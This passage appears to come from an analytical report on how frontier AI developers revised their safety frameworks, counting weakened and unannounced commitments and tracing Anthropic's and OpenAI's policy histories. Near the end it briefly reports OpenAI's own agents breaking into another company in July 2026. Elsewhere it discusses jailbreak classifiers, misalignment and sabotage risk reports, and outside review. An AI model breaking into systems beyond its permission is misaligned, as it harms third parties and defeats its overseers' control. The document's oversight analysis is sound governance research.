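strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes = (14 + 10) ÷ 42 = 0.57

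lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 10 ÷ 42 = 0.24

The strict rate suits readers who want to know what happened to a particular promise, while the lenient rate suits readers who are willing to start from a hint and compare the two documents themselves.

### How much the frameworks changed

| Revision | Existing commitments | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
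|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
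| Naver, July 2026 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions, February 2025 to June 2026 | 42 to 48 each time | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Across the twelve revisions, the companies materially changed 306 of 536 existing commitments, or 57 per cent, which rigid organisations don't do. The percentage would be lower if it included Anthropic's small revisions since February 2026. In the one that Zhu traced, 56 of 61 commitments stayed the same.

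Rigidity remains possible at the five companies that have never issued a new version. Magic published its framework in July 2024, and Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Nvidia published theirs in February 2025. The published text can't show whether their capabilities and the threats have changed too little to need a revision, or whether nobody at these companies is using the document.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened, removed or moved the commitment. These include 54 mixed changes. Excluding them lowers the share to 70 per cent, and if all 54 were counted as strengthening, it would still be 58 per cent.

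Zhu's count probably also overstates weakening because of a ceiling effect. It treats a plain statement of practice, such as "we test every model", as equal to "we will test every model", so many commitments start at the top of the scale for wording. They can still become broader, but their wording can only get weaker. The count also gives every commitment equal weight, so dropping an item from a monitoring list counts as much as dropping a promise to stop development.

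The 75 per cent figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, weakenings fall to 48 per cent of all material changes. This may be too generous to the companies, because a new commitment can be trivial or hedged. Still, several frameworks replaced old promises with a larger number of new ones, so the 75 per cent figure alone would wrongly suggest that the frameworks were shrinking. The additions fit the constant reform that Bromley and Powell expect under means-ends decoupling, though they don't show that the new procedures are useless.

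### What readers could learn from the companies' accounts

In the eight revisions that came with an account, Zhu found that 64 per cent of material changes were silent under the strict reading and 30 per cent under the lenient one. The rates fell to 49 and 20 per cent when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments.

Longer explanations did not cover the changes much more fully. Anthropic explained its February 2026 revision in about 14,000 words, giving its reasons at length, but fully announced only 28 of 86 material changes. Google DeepMind covered its April 2026 revision in 358 words and fully announced 14 of 27. Zhu suggests that the number of separate items in an account matters more than its length, since accounts with more items tended to have lower strict rates (a rank correlation of −0.58). The evidence is thin because it covers only eight revisions,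 and the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes they had to cover.

A redline is a marked-up copy of the old text that shows every edit. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, though not for the largest. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's accompanying summaries did not fully announce two of them. But a redline marks punctuation edits as clearly as changes to commitments, so Zhu wants developers to also list each material change and state its direction.

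Since 1 January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify their frameworks. The strict rate was 60 per cent in the three revisions before that date and 67 per cent in the five after it, while the share of weakenings fell from 78 to 72 per cent across all twelve revisions. These figures show no sign that companies have become more open, but the two periods contain different mixes of companies, which may hide some effect of the law.

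### Did the companies hide the loosening?

The companies did not fully announce 70 per cent of weakenings (130 of 187), but only 52 per cent of strengthenings (28 of 54) went without a full announcement. Zhu argues that this fits decoupling better than structural secrecy. Under structural secrecy, the people who write the change log report the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest, but they have no obvious reason to overlook weakenings more often than strengthenings. Under decoupling, a company uses its framework to impress outsiders, so it has a reason to describe its new protections and say little about the ones it has relaxed. Zhu does not claim that anyone meant to mislead, and accepts that the writers may simply be keen on the new measures.

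This interpretation is plausible, but the numbers behind it are fragile. Under the lenient reading the difference almost disappears, as companies left 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings out of their accounts altogether. With weakenings, they were more likely to mention the general area without saying that the commitment had become weaker.

The coding rules can produce such a difference without any concealment. Suppose a company tightens nine security rules, loosens one, and announces that it has tightened its security rules. Zhu would count the nine tightened rules as announced and the loosened one as only partly announced. The announcement misleads readers about the loosened rule, but most people would summarise the ten changes the same way.

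Most of the gap comes from Google DeepMind, which fully announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings and none of its 23 weakenings. Without its two revisions, the strict rates are 65 per cent for weakenings and 59 per cent for strengthenings, a difference that could easily be chance. Five of the other six revisions still show a gap in the same direction, but one of those five contains only two strengthenings and three contain only four each.

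The companies did not fully announce 62 per cent of their new commitments. This is another problem for the decoupling explanation, which predicts that a company will publicise such additions. Meta fully announced only 15 of the 57 commitments it added. A company that wanted credit for its framework would hardly have left out most of its improvements, so hasty summarising seems a better explanation in Meta's case.

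The coding is also open to some doubt. Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, helped with the first pass, and all the later checks on Zhu's decisions used Claude models too. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic is one of the companies in the study, though its rates were close to the average. Two of the models checked a sample of 50 entries and agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material and which way they went. They agreed much less about what the companies had announced, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.67.

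Nearly all of that disagreement was about the line between announced and partly announced, which is also where the gap between weakenings and strengthenings appears. Earlier corrections had also cut the overall lenient rate from 53 to 30 per cent, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64. The finding that companies leave a lot out of their accounts is therefore much more secure than the finding that they favour good news.

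### Adaptation or weakening?

Zhu's definition of weakening includes both dropping a useless test and dropping a useful one to meet a launch date, so the study can't distinguish changes that reflect learning from those that relax safety standards.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, such as whether the company says how much risk it will accept and whether it has an executive in charge of risk. The criteria come from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI got 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without inventing anything new.

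Firm promises score better than discretionary ones under this method, whether or not the company keeps them. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model and its test results), although its framework promised to share evaluation results. They also found that companies outside the leading five had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent on external review because it promises yearly outside audits. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework. One explanation they consider is that companies find it easier to make ambitious promises when they face less pressure to carry them out, though policy-practice decoupling would produce the same pattern.

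Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost marks on several criteria. Stelling and colleagues concluded that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening. They did not conclude that the companies had become less safe. Some original commitments may have been badly designed, and a company can simplify its public text while improving its private procedures.

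In its February 2026 revision, which some cite as evidence that a company can explain itself, Anthropic gave reasons for its largest change but left readers to find most of the others. Outsiders need a complete list of changes as well as the reasons, because they can't question a change they haven't noticed. Publishing even a self-serving reason is useful, because others can then test it.

### Google DeepMind's missing "2x"

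Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model met the threshold if it could be used, or had been used, to make AI progress substantially faster ("e.g. 2x") than in 2020–2024. The September 2025 version gives no number and compares progress with "historical rates". Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Removing the dates matters more than removing the number, because the company can now measure against a later, faster period. Suppose AI progress ran at a speed of 1 in 2020–2024 and 1.5 in 2025, and a new model raises it to 2.4. That is 2.4 times the 2020–2024 speed, which is clearly over the old threshold, but only 1.6 times the 2025 speed, which the company could argue isn't substantial. *Silent Revision* treats examples as only illustrative, so under its rule deleting "e.g. 2x" might not count as a material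 change on its own. With the vaguer wording, a cautious company could also decide that 1.5 times is enough to meet the threshold.

Another edit to the same sentence is harder to defend. The threshold used to cover a model that "can or has been used" to speed up research, but now covers only one that "has been used" to do so. A capability threshold should give the company warning before the danger arrives, but a model can now cross this one only after it has accelerated the research. The company might reply that its own research speed is the best available test of this ability. It does say it uses such information, alongside evaluations, to judge whether a model is near the threshold.

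The same revision made other commitments less definite. Stelling and colleagues point out that the earlier version named three internal councils that could review decisions, while the later one refers to an "appropriate governance function". The company also said in the earlier version that it would update its safety cases, but in the later one it said that it may do so if necessary.

The next revision, version 3.1 of April 2026, was mostly stricter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, calls it a meaningful improvement. The new version introduced "tracked capability levels", which call for assessment and protection when a model could do significant but not yet severe harm. It also raised the recommended security for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, adding defences against insiders and well-resourced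 criminals.

Both improvements have gaps. The reviewer notes that the new level for weapons differs from the old one only in saying "significant" instead of "severe", and that the framework doesn't explain how the two differ in practice. The security level is only a recommendation, so Google DeepMind can accept less if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

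According to the GovAI review, version 3.1 is the only edition without a press release. Google DeepMind instead added a note to its September 2025 post, so the stricter revision got less publicity than the looser one. A company using its framework mainly for show would probably have given the stricter revision more publicity.

Version 3.1 was still the newest edition on 23 September 2026, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Google also appears to be using it. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model from October, contains a separate assessment against the tracked level for weapons. A report written for publication can't show how carefully staff did the work, but it is better evidence of practice than the framework alone.

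### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta's revision of April 2026 is the largest expansion in the study. For a model at the "high" risk level, Meta replaced the instruction "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", as its change log states. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old version also told staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level. The new version requires strong evidence that the protections will withstand deliberate attack before Meta releases the model. Zhu codes this change as mixed, and the study counts mixed changes as weakenings.

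An earlier, much shorter edit by Meta is more troubling. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework file without changing the version number, so anyone who had downloaded the framework in February would have had no reason to think their copy was out of date. The original covered models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones, while the replacement covers only those that exceed them. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file in this way, and Meta's was the only one with material changes.

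Microsoft fully announced only 3 of its 21 material changes, giving it the highest strict rate in the study. Its move from six-monthly to yearly discussions of the framework may be the clearest hint of compliance culture in any of these revisions. Microsoft said it wanted to align the schedule with regulatory obligations. A legal minimum of one review a year would not stop a company from holding two, so Microsoft seems to have let the legal requirement replace its own stricter one. It may have found that the extra discussion achieved nothing, but it did not say so.

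xAI has no silent revision rate because it has published no account of any of its four revisions. A company can therefore avoid a bad score by explaining nothing at all. If all 88 of xAI's material changes counted as silent, the strict rate for the whole industry would rise from 64 to 71 per cent, and the lenient rate from 30 to 43.

Several of xAI's changes replaced a definite commitment with a discretionary one. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had removed the commitment to outside testing from the August version, under which it "may" notify the authorities. In June 2026 xAI also dropped its limit on how often a model may lie on MASK, a test of honesty. The limit was just under half the time, so it can't have been much of a constraint, but an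 outsider could at least check it.

The timing of another deletion is suspicious. xAI's February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded them in cyberattack tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. In August xAI published the final framework without them. It may have decided that the tests were a poor measure of danger, which would have been a good reason to remove the thresholds from a draft, but it has never said so.

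## Anthropic's revisions, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Counting the changes, as *Silent Revision* does, can't separate learning from loosening, but for Anthropic there is more to go on. The company has published reasons for its changes, the man who led the largest rewrite has described how the old rules affected people's work, and METR has examined some of the private evidence behind the company's later claims. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still the current version in mid-November, records the main changes:

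| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and an implied duty to pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | A longer interval between tests, and general requirements in place of many detailed ones |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
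| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | A security standard that covers fewer kinds of insider |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A complete rewrite, which dropped the implied pause and added roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | A clearer threshold for automated AI research, and a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the company's trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
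| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | A revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Another revision of the automated-research threshold; unredacted risk reports for fewer staff |

### Three days late

The first policy required tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had finished the latest round of tests three days late. It then changed the policy to require tests every six months or after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power combined with the efficiency of the training method).

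Anthropic's better reason for adding three months to the interval was that the shorter one had made teams test often when they should have been testing thoroughly and improving their methods. A three-day delay hardly justifies the change. Keeping a trigger tied to compute also reduces some of the risk of a longer interval, since a model that grows quickly gets tested sooner.

Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) lists three other shortfalls from that year. Staff had replaced the specified tests of autonomy with ones they thought better, without first amending the policy. Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required.

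The late round and the replaced tests support the view that obeying the letter of a rule can make safety work worse, if Anthropic is right that both produced better tests. The missing techniques don't support this view, because no rule stopped staff from using them, and a longer interval would have helped only if staff had left them out for lack of time. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance, which fits this mixture of faults.

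Version 2.0 also loosened something more important, the escape clause that set out when Anthropic might relax its restrictions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, traces the change. The policy's first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing on an imminent global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic might also relax its restrictions if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The changelog's long list of notable changes in version 2.0 omits this one and describes the commitment to adequate safeguards as maintained.

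### Insiders and the security standard

Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025. Shortly before, on 14 May, it narrowed the range of attackers that the standard's security requirements covered. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning skilled employees under a government's control. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

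Anthropic argued that theft by an employee was not the main danger. ASL-3 is meant to stop large numbers of people with modest skills from using a model to make weapons, and such people are more likely to get unrestricted help through a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats its safeguards, than through an engineer who steals the weights. Few employees could steal them anyway.

This argument may well be right, but it doesn't depend on new evidence. Anthropic could have made it months earlier, and did so only when it would soon have to comply with the standard. Holden Karnofsky, who was working on the policy at the time, recalls that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. The edit therefore resolved a real ambiguity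 in the way that was easier for the company.

### Dropping the implied pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that promise. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The evidence about danger had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.
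- Governments had moved slowly, so the help that Anthropic had hoped for at higher levels of danger was not coming.
- A single company might find the higher safeguards impossible. The research organisation RAND has described its strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have solved the third problem by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It now publishes one list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, including keeping the ASL-3 protections, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do, including security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen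 them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic removed one requirement when it was close to taking effect. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which the policy did not require. METR (2026) reviewed that report in March.

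### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He defends the new policy on his own behalf, not the company's. Few people know more about how the old policy worked, but his role in the rewrite also gives him a strong reason to favour the new one.

He argues that a firm commitment helps only if the people who made it predicted the future well enough to choose the right one. Otherwise, it can do harm in several ways. For example, people who find a requirement unreasonable may work hard to meet its wording and neglect its purpose, though he presents this more as a danger than as something he saw at Anthropic.

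To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic put a lot of work into limiting how fast data could leave its network, which makes it harder to steal a model's very large files. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it drew people away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

The most serious harm Karnofsky describes is to the company's judgement. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers by then, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without a pause that might last years. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous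 abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made an unreasonable decision, but a threshold is of little use if the people who monitor it can't report that a model has crossed it without severely damaging the company.

The auditors in Gujarat were in a similar position, because they could lose next year's fee by reporting an honest reading. The reform there changed who chose and paid the auditor, and left the penalties for polluters in place. Anthropic did roughly the opposite, removing the penalty and continuing to do most of the measuring itself. Karnofsky answers that there are hardly any suitable outside reviewers, partly because so many people in AI safety have friends at Anthropic or may hope for donations from its staff.

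### The commitment that worked

Karnofsky also gives the best evidence against his own position. He believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on biological and chemical weapons much better than they would have without something very like the old policy. Researchers prioritised classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, largely because of pressure from the policy.

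Besides building the classifiers, Anthropic had to fit them into its products, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that companies reselling Claude used them too. This work involved departments with different priorities. A public goal, and a senior official responsible for overseeing it, got them to cooperate. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but he has no doubt that the policy produced it.

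Karnofsky concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He attributes most of the pressure to everyone knowing that the company's leaders had publicly backed the goal. Anthropic's own explanation of the old policy puts more weight on safeguards being a requirement for launching a model. If Karnofsky is right, public goals with no penalty attached should work nearly as well, but they won't if the pressure came mainly from the launch requirement. The jailbreak case can't show which explanation is right, because the goal was public, achievable and a condition of launching.

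His account also contains some evidence of rigidity. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year to get it, which is a long time for a company whose models change every few months. He complains that people treated the original policy as sacred. But many of those who resisted thought the pause was the most valuable part of the policy, so it is hard to attribute their resistance to devotion to rules for their own sake.

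### The case for being bound

A commitment doesn't constrain a company that revises it whenever it starts to bind. Anthropic lengthened its test interval after missing it, narrowed its security standard the month it took effect, and dropped the requirement about junior researchers' work when it could hardly tell whether a model had reached that point. Each change had a sensible reason, but that doesn't answer the objection. People bind themselves in advance because they expect to find sensible reasons to change course when they are under pressure.

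The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made future cooperation between developers and governments harder. He gives the company credit for saying so in advance. In a second post, he adds that Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, so everything now depends on trust. He also cites the researcher Peter Wildeford, who thinks that if Anthropic doesn't meet its own recommendations for the industry even while it is ahead, voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

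Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Karnofsky doubts that any leading developer would have paused for long because of such a policy. He thinks a pause would have looked alarmist while the evidence remained ambiguous, and that some rivals would have seen it as an opportunity. He also thinks it was better to revise the policy early and on principle than to abandon it at the last moment.

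The change took a year, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Anthropic rewrites its policy on a whim. Karnofsky also doubts that anyone would have paused. This is a weaker defence, because it means outsiders relied on a promise that at least one of its main authors never expected a company to keep. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise would be kept.

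Williams and Freund initially opposed the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. They accept that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that went ahead after promising to pause would have faced public scrutiny, and perhaps regulators. It won't face the same reaction if it admits to high risk in a report and then justifies the release. But they had never thought a pause likely. They compare three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other protections. They prefer the last, because a company that relied on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its own model added little to the danger.

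They also worry that rivals who modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will copy the loosening without the new reporting. The evidence so far is mixed. Within about two months of the rewrite, Meta had dropped its instruction not to release high-risk models, while Google DeepMind had made its framework mostly stricter. Both changes may have been unrelated to Anthropic's.

Williams and Freund would have liked more commitments that put little burden on Anthropic, such as a minimum number of staff for the new safety goals or a board vote before Anthropic releases any model above a certain capability level. Neither would force Anthropic to fall behind its rivals, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why the policy lacks them.

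### Roadmaps and risk reports

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says it will grade itself against these goals, but that they aren't hard commitments. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. By April 2026 it had met two goals, launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. The goal of launching research projects was easy to meet, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed ones.

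A harder goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could do this by January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. This is the best evidence so far that a goal can work without a penalty for missing it, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

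Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, covering its models together, including the more dangerous ones it uses only internally. It must say how high it thinks the risk is, why it is going ahead, and where its safeguards have departed from the previous report. The second report, from August 2026, raised the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in the company's classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186 pages.

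That gap affected the protections that Karnofsky counts as the old policy's main success. A firm commitment got the classifiers built but did not ensure that they covered everything they should. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the failure, which a company writing these reports only to impress outsiders would probably have left out.

### Who checks the reports

The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the automated-research threshold, and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic has sought some reviews voluntarily. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of the first report that argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not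 adequately support this conclusion, and Anthropic prepared changes to the text in response to the review.

METR got much deeper access that autumn, including private data and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic nonetheless redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. Both reasons are plausible, and the second would apply to almost any good evidence on this subject.

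Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from its board. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of any risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested a review of the August report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the trust and the board must both approve the report. The board decides on changes to the policy itself and only has to consult the trust.

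Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and can report to someone other than the official who runs the policy. Anthropic must investigate, protect the person from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. It does not have to tell the public about breaches, even confirmed ones that affect safety. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could find a missed deadline but would not assess the quality of a test.

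Version 3.4 weakened one of the internal checks. All staff with ordinary clearance used to be entitled to read the unredacted risk reports, but Anthropic now has to share them with only 200 people. Anthropic gave its growth and the sensitivity of some evidence as reasons for the change. But the policy relies on employees who have seen the full text to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer employees can now do that.

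### A threshold crossed on a forecast

The automated-research threshold was the first real test of Karnofsky's claim that the old penalties distorted judgement. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has doubled the speed of progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

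This is a much harder test than doubling researchers' output. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Yet METR estimated that the company's models had improved only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below 2.

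Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR recalculated it from the private version of the report and got 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

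Anthropic had revised the definition on 8 July, a week before the date that review refers to. Under version 3.4, the threshold doesn't count as crossed if AI is only making up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. The company explained the change openly, and its reason was coherent, since the threshold is supposed to detect a self-reinforcing process. Still, this was the second revision of the same threshold in about three months, and a company that keeps refining a definition when it is close to the threshold needs an outsider to check whether the changes loosen or tighten it.

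On 10 November 2026, in a document for its planned stock market flotation, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In a version from eight days earlier, the company had admitted that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. Acting on a forecast is a sensible response to that problem, because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them.

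Karnofsky's theory predicts this. Nine months after the penalty disappeared, the company was willing to say that it had crossed a line before the evidence forced it to. But METR had published its findings five days earlier, and a company that misleads investors in such a document can face legal consequences, so either could also explain the declaration. The declaration also had smaller consequences than it would have had in 2025. It therefore shows that people report bad news more readily when the consequences are small, which is only half of what a safety framework needs. By 19 November Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written article that cites the Financial Times.

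### When Anthropic has to wait

Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to delay development or release in two situations involving a "highly capable" model. In the first, Anthropic has built such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If the lead lasts four months and the safeguards take ten, the duty to wait ends six months before the safeguards are ready.

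In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, and it must wait until its own are at least as good. The policy therefore requires no delay in a close race if even one competitor is careless, which is the situation that worried Anthropic when it wrote version 3.0.

These rules are very unlikely to have required any pause between August and early November 2026. Until 10 November, Anthropic stated in its stock market documents that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. If managers held back training or a release in those months, they were almost certainly using the freedom to pause that version 3.1 had spelled out. The same seems true of an earlier delay to the model Mythos. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited that delay in October when Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed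 version 3.0 among its failings. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions Amodei cited were costly, but thinks circumstances forced several of them.

A pause that managers choose is in one way better evidence that they care about safety than a pause that a rule imposes, because they could have continued training. A voluntary pause is also easier to end, because nobody outside the company can say what conditions must be met before training resumes, or object that they haven't been met.

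The November announcement may not have changed this. It concerned Anthropic's rate of progress and its future models, while the duties to delay and to obtain an outside review apply to particular models that have crossed the threshold. The safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not crossed it.

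## OpenAI's framework before and after the 2026 incidents

Anthropic spent a year rewriting its policy without an accident to prompt it. OpenAI changed how it trains and tests models within weeks of an accident in July 2026, when its own agents broke into another company. But by early December it did not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. The existing version required some of the changes and was unrelated to others.

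### From four levels to two

The beta version of December 2023 tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. Each model was rated low, medium, high or critical for each danger. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it rated high or lower. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked having one threshold for deployment and another for further training. He also warned that no tester can draw out everything that people on the internet will later get from a model, so thresholds need a margin.

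OpenAI replaced the beta version of its framework in April 2025, changing all but 9 of its 41 commitments by Zhu's count. It dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, which it said had played no part in running the framework. OpenAI now requires safeguards before deploying a model rated High, and also during development for a model rated Critical. Both versions allowed OpenAI to release a dangerous model once its safeguards were good enough, so the change is smaller than the new labels make it appear.

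The bigger change was in how OpenAI judged the safeguards. It used to rerun the ability tests on the safeguarded model, a method it now calls flawed. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will do badly on a test about pathogens, even if an attacker could quickly get round the refusals. Under Version 2, OpenAI assesses each safeguard separately.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead handle it through its rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document written to meet legal requirements, again covers part of the subject, under "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

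Version 2 also added the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to a less careful rival. OpenAI does not appear to have announced using it in 2026. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI tightened its safeguards that year without knowing what its rivals were doing, and said this had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

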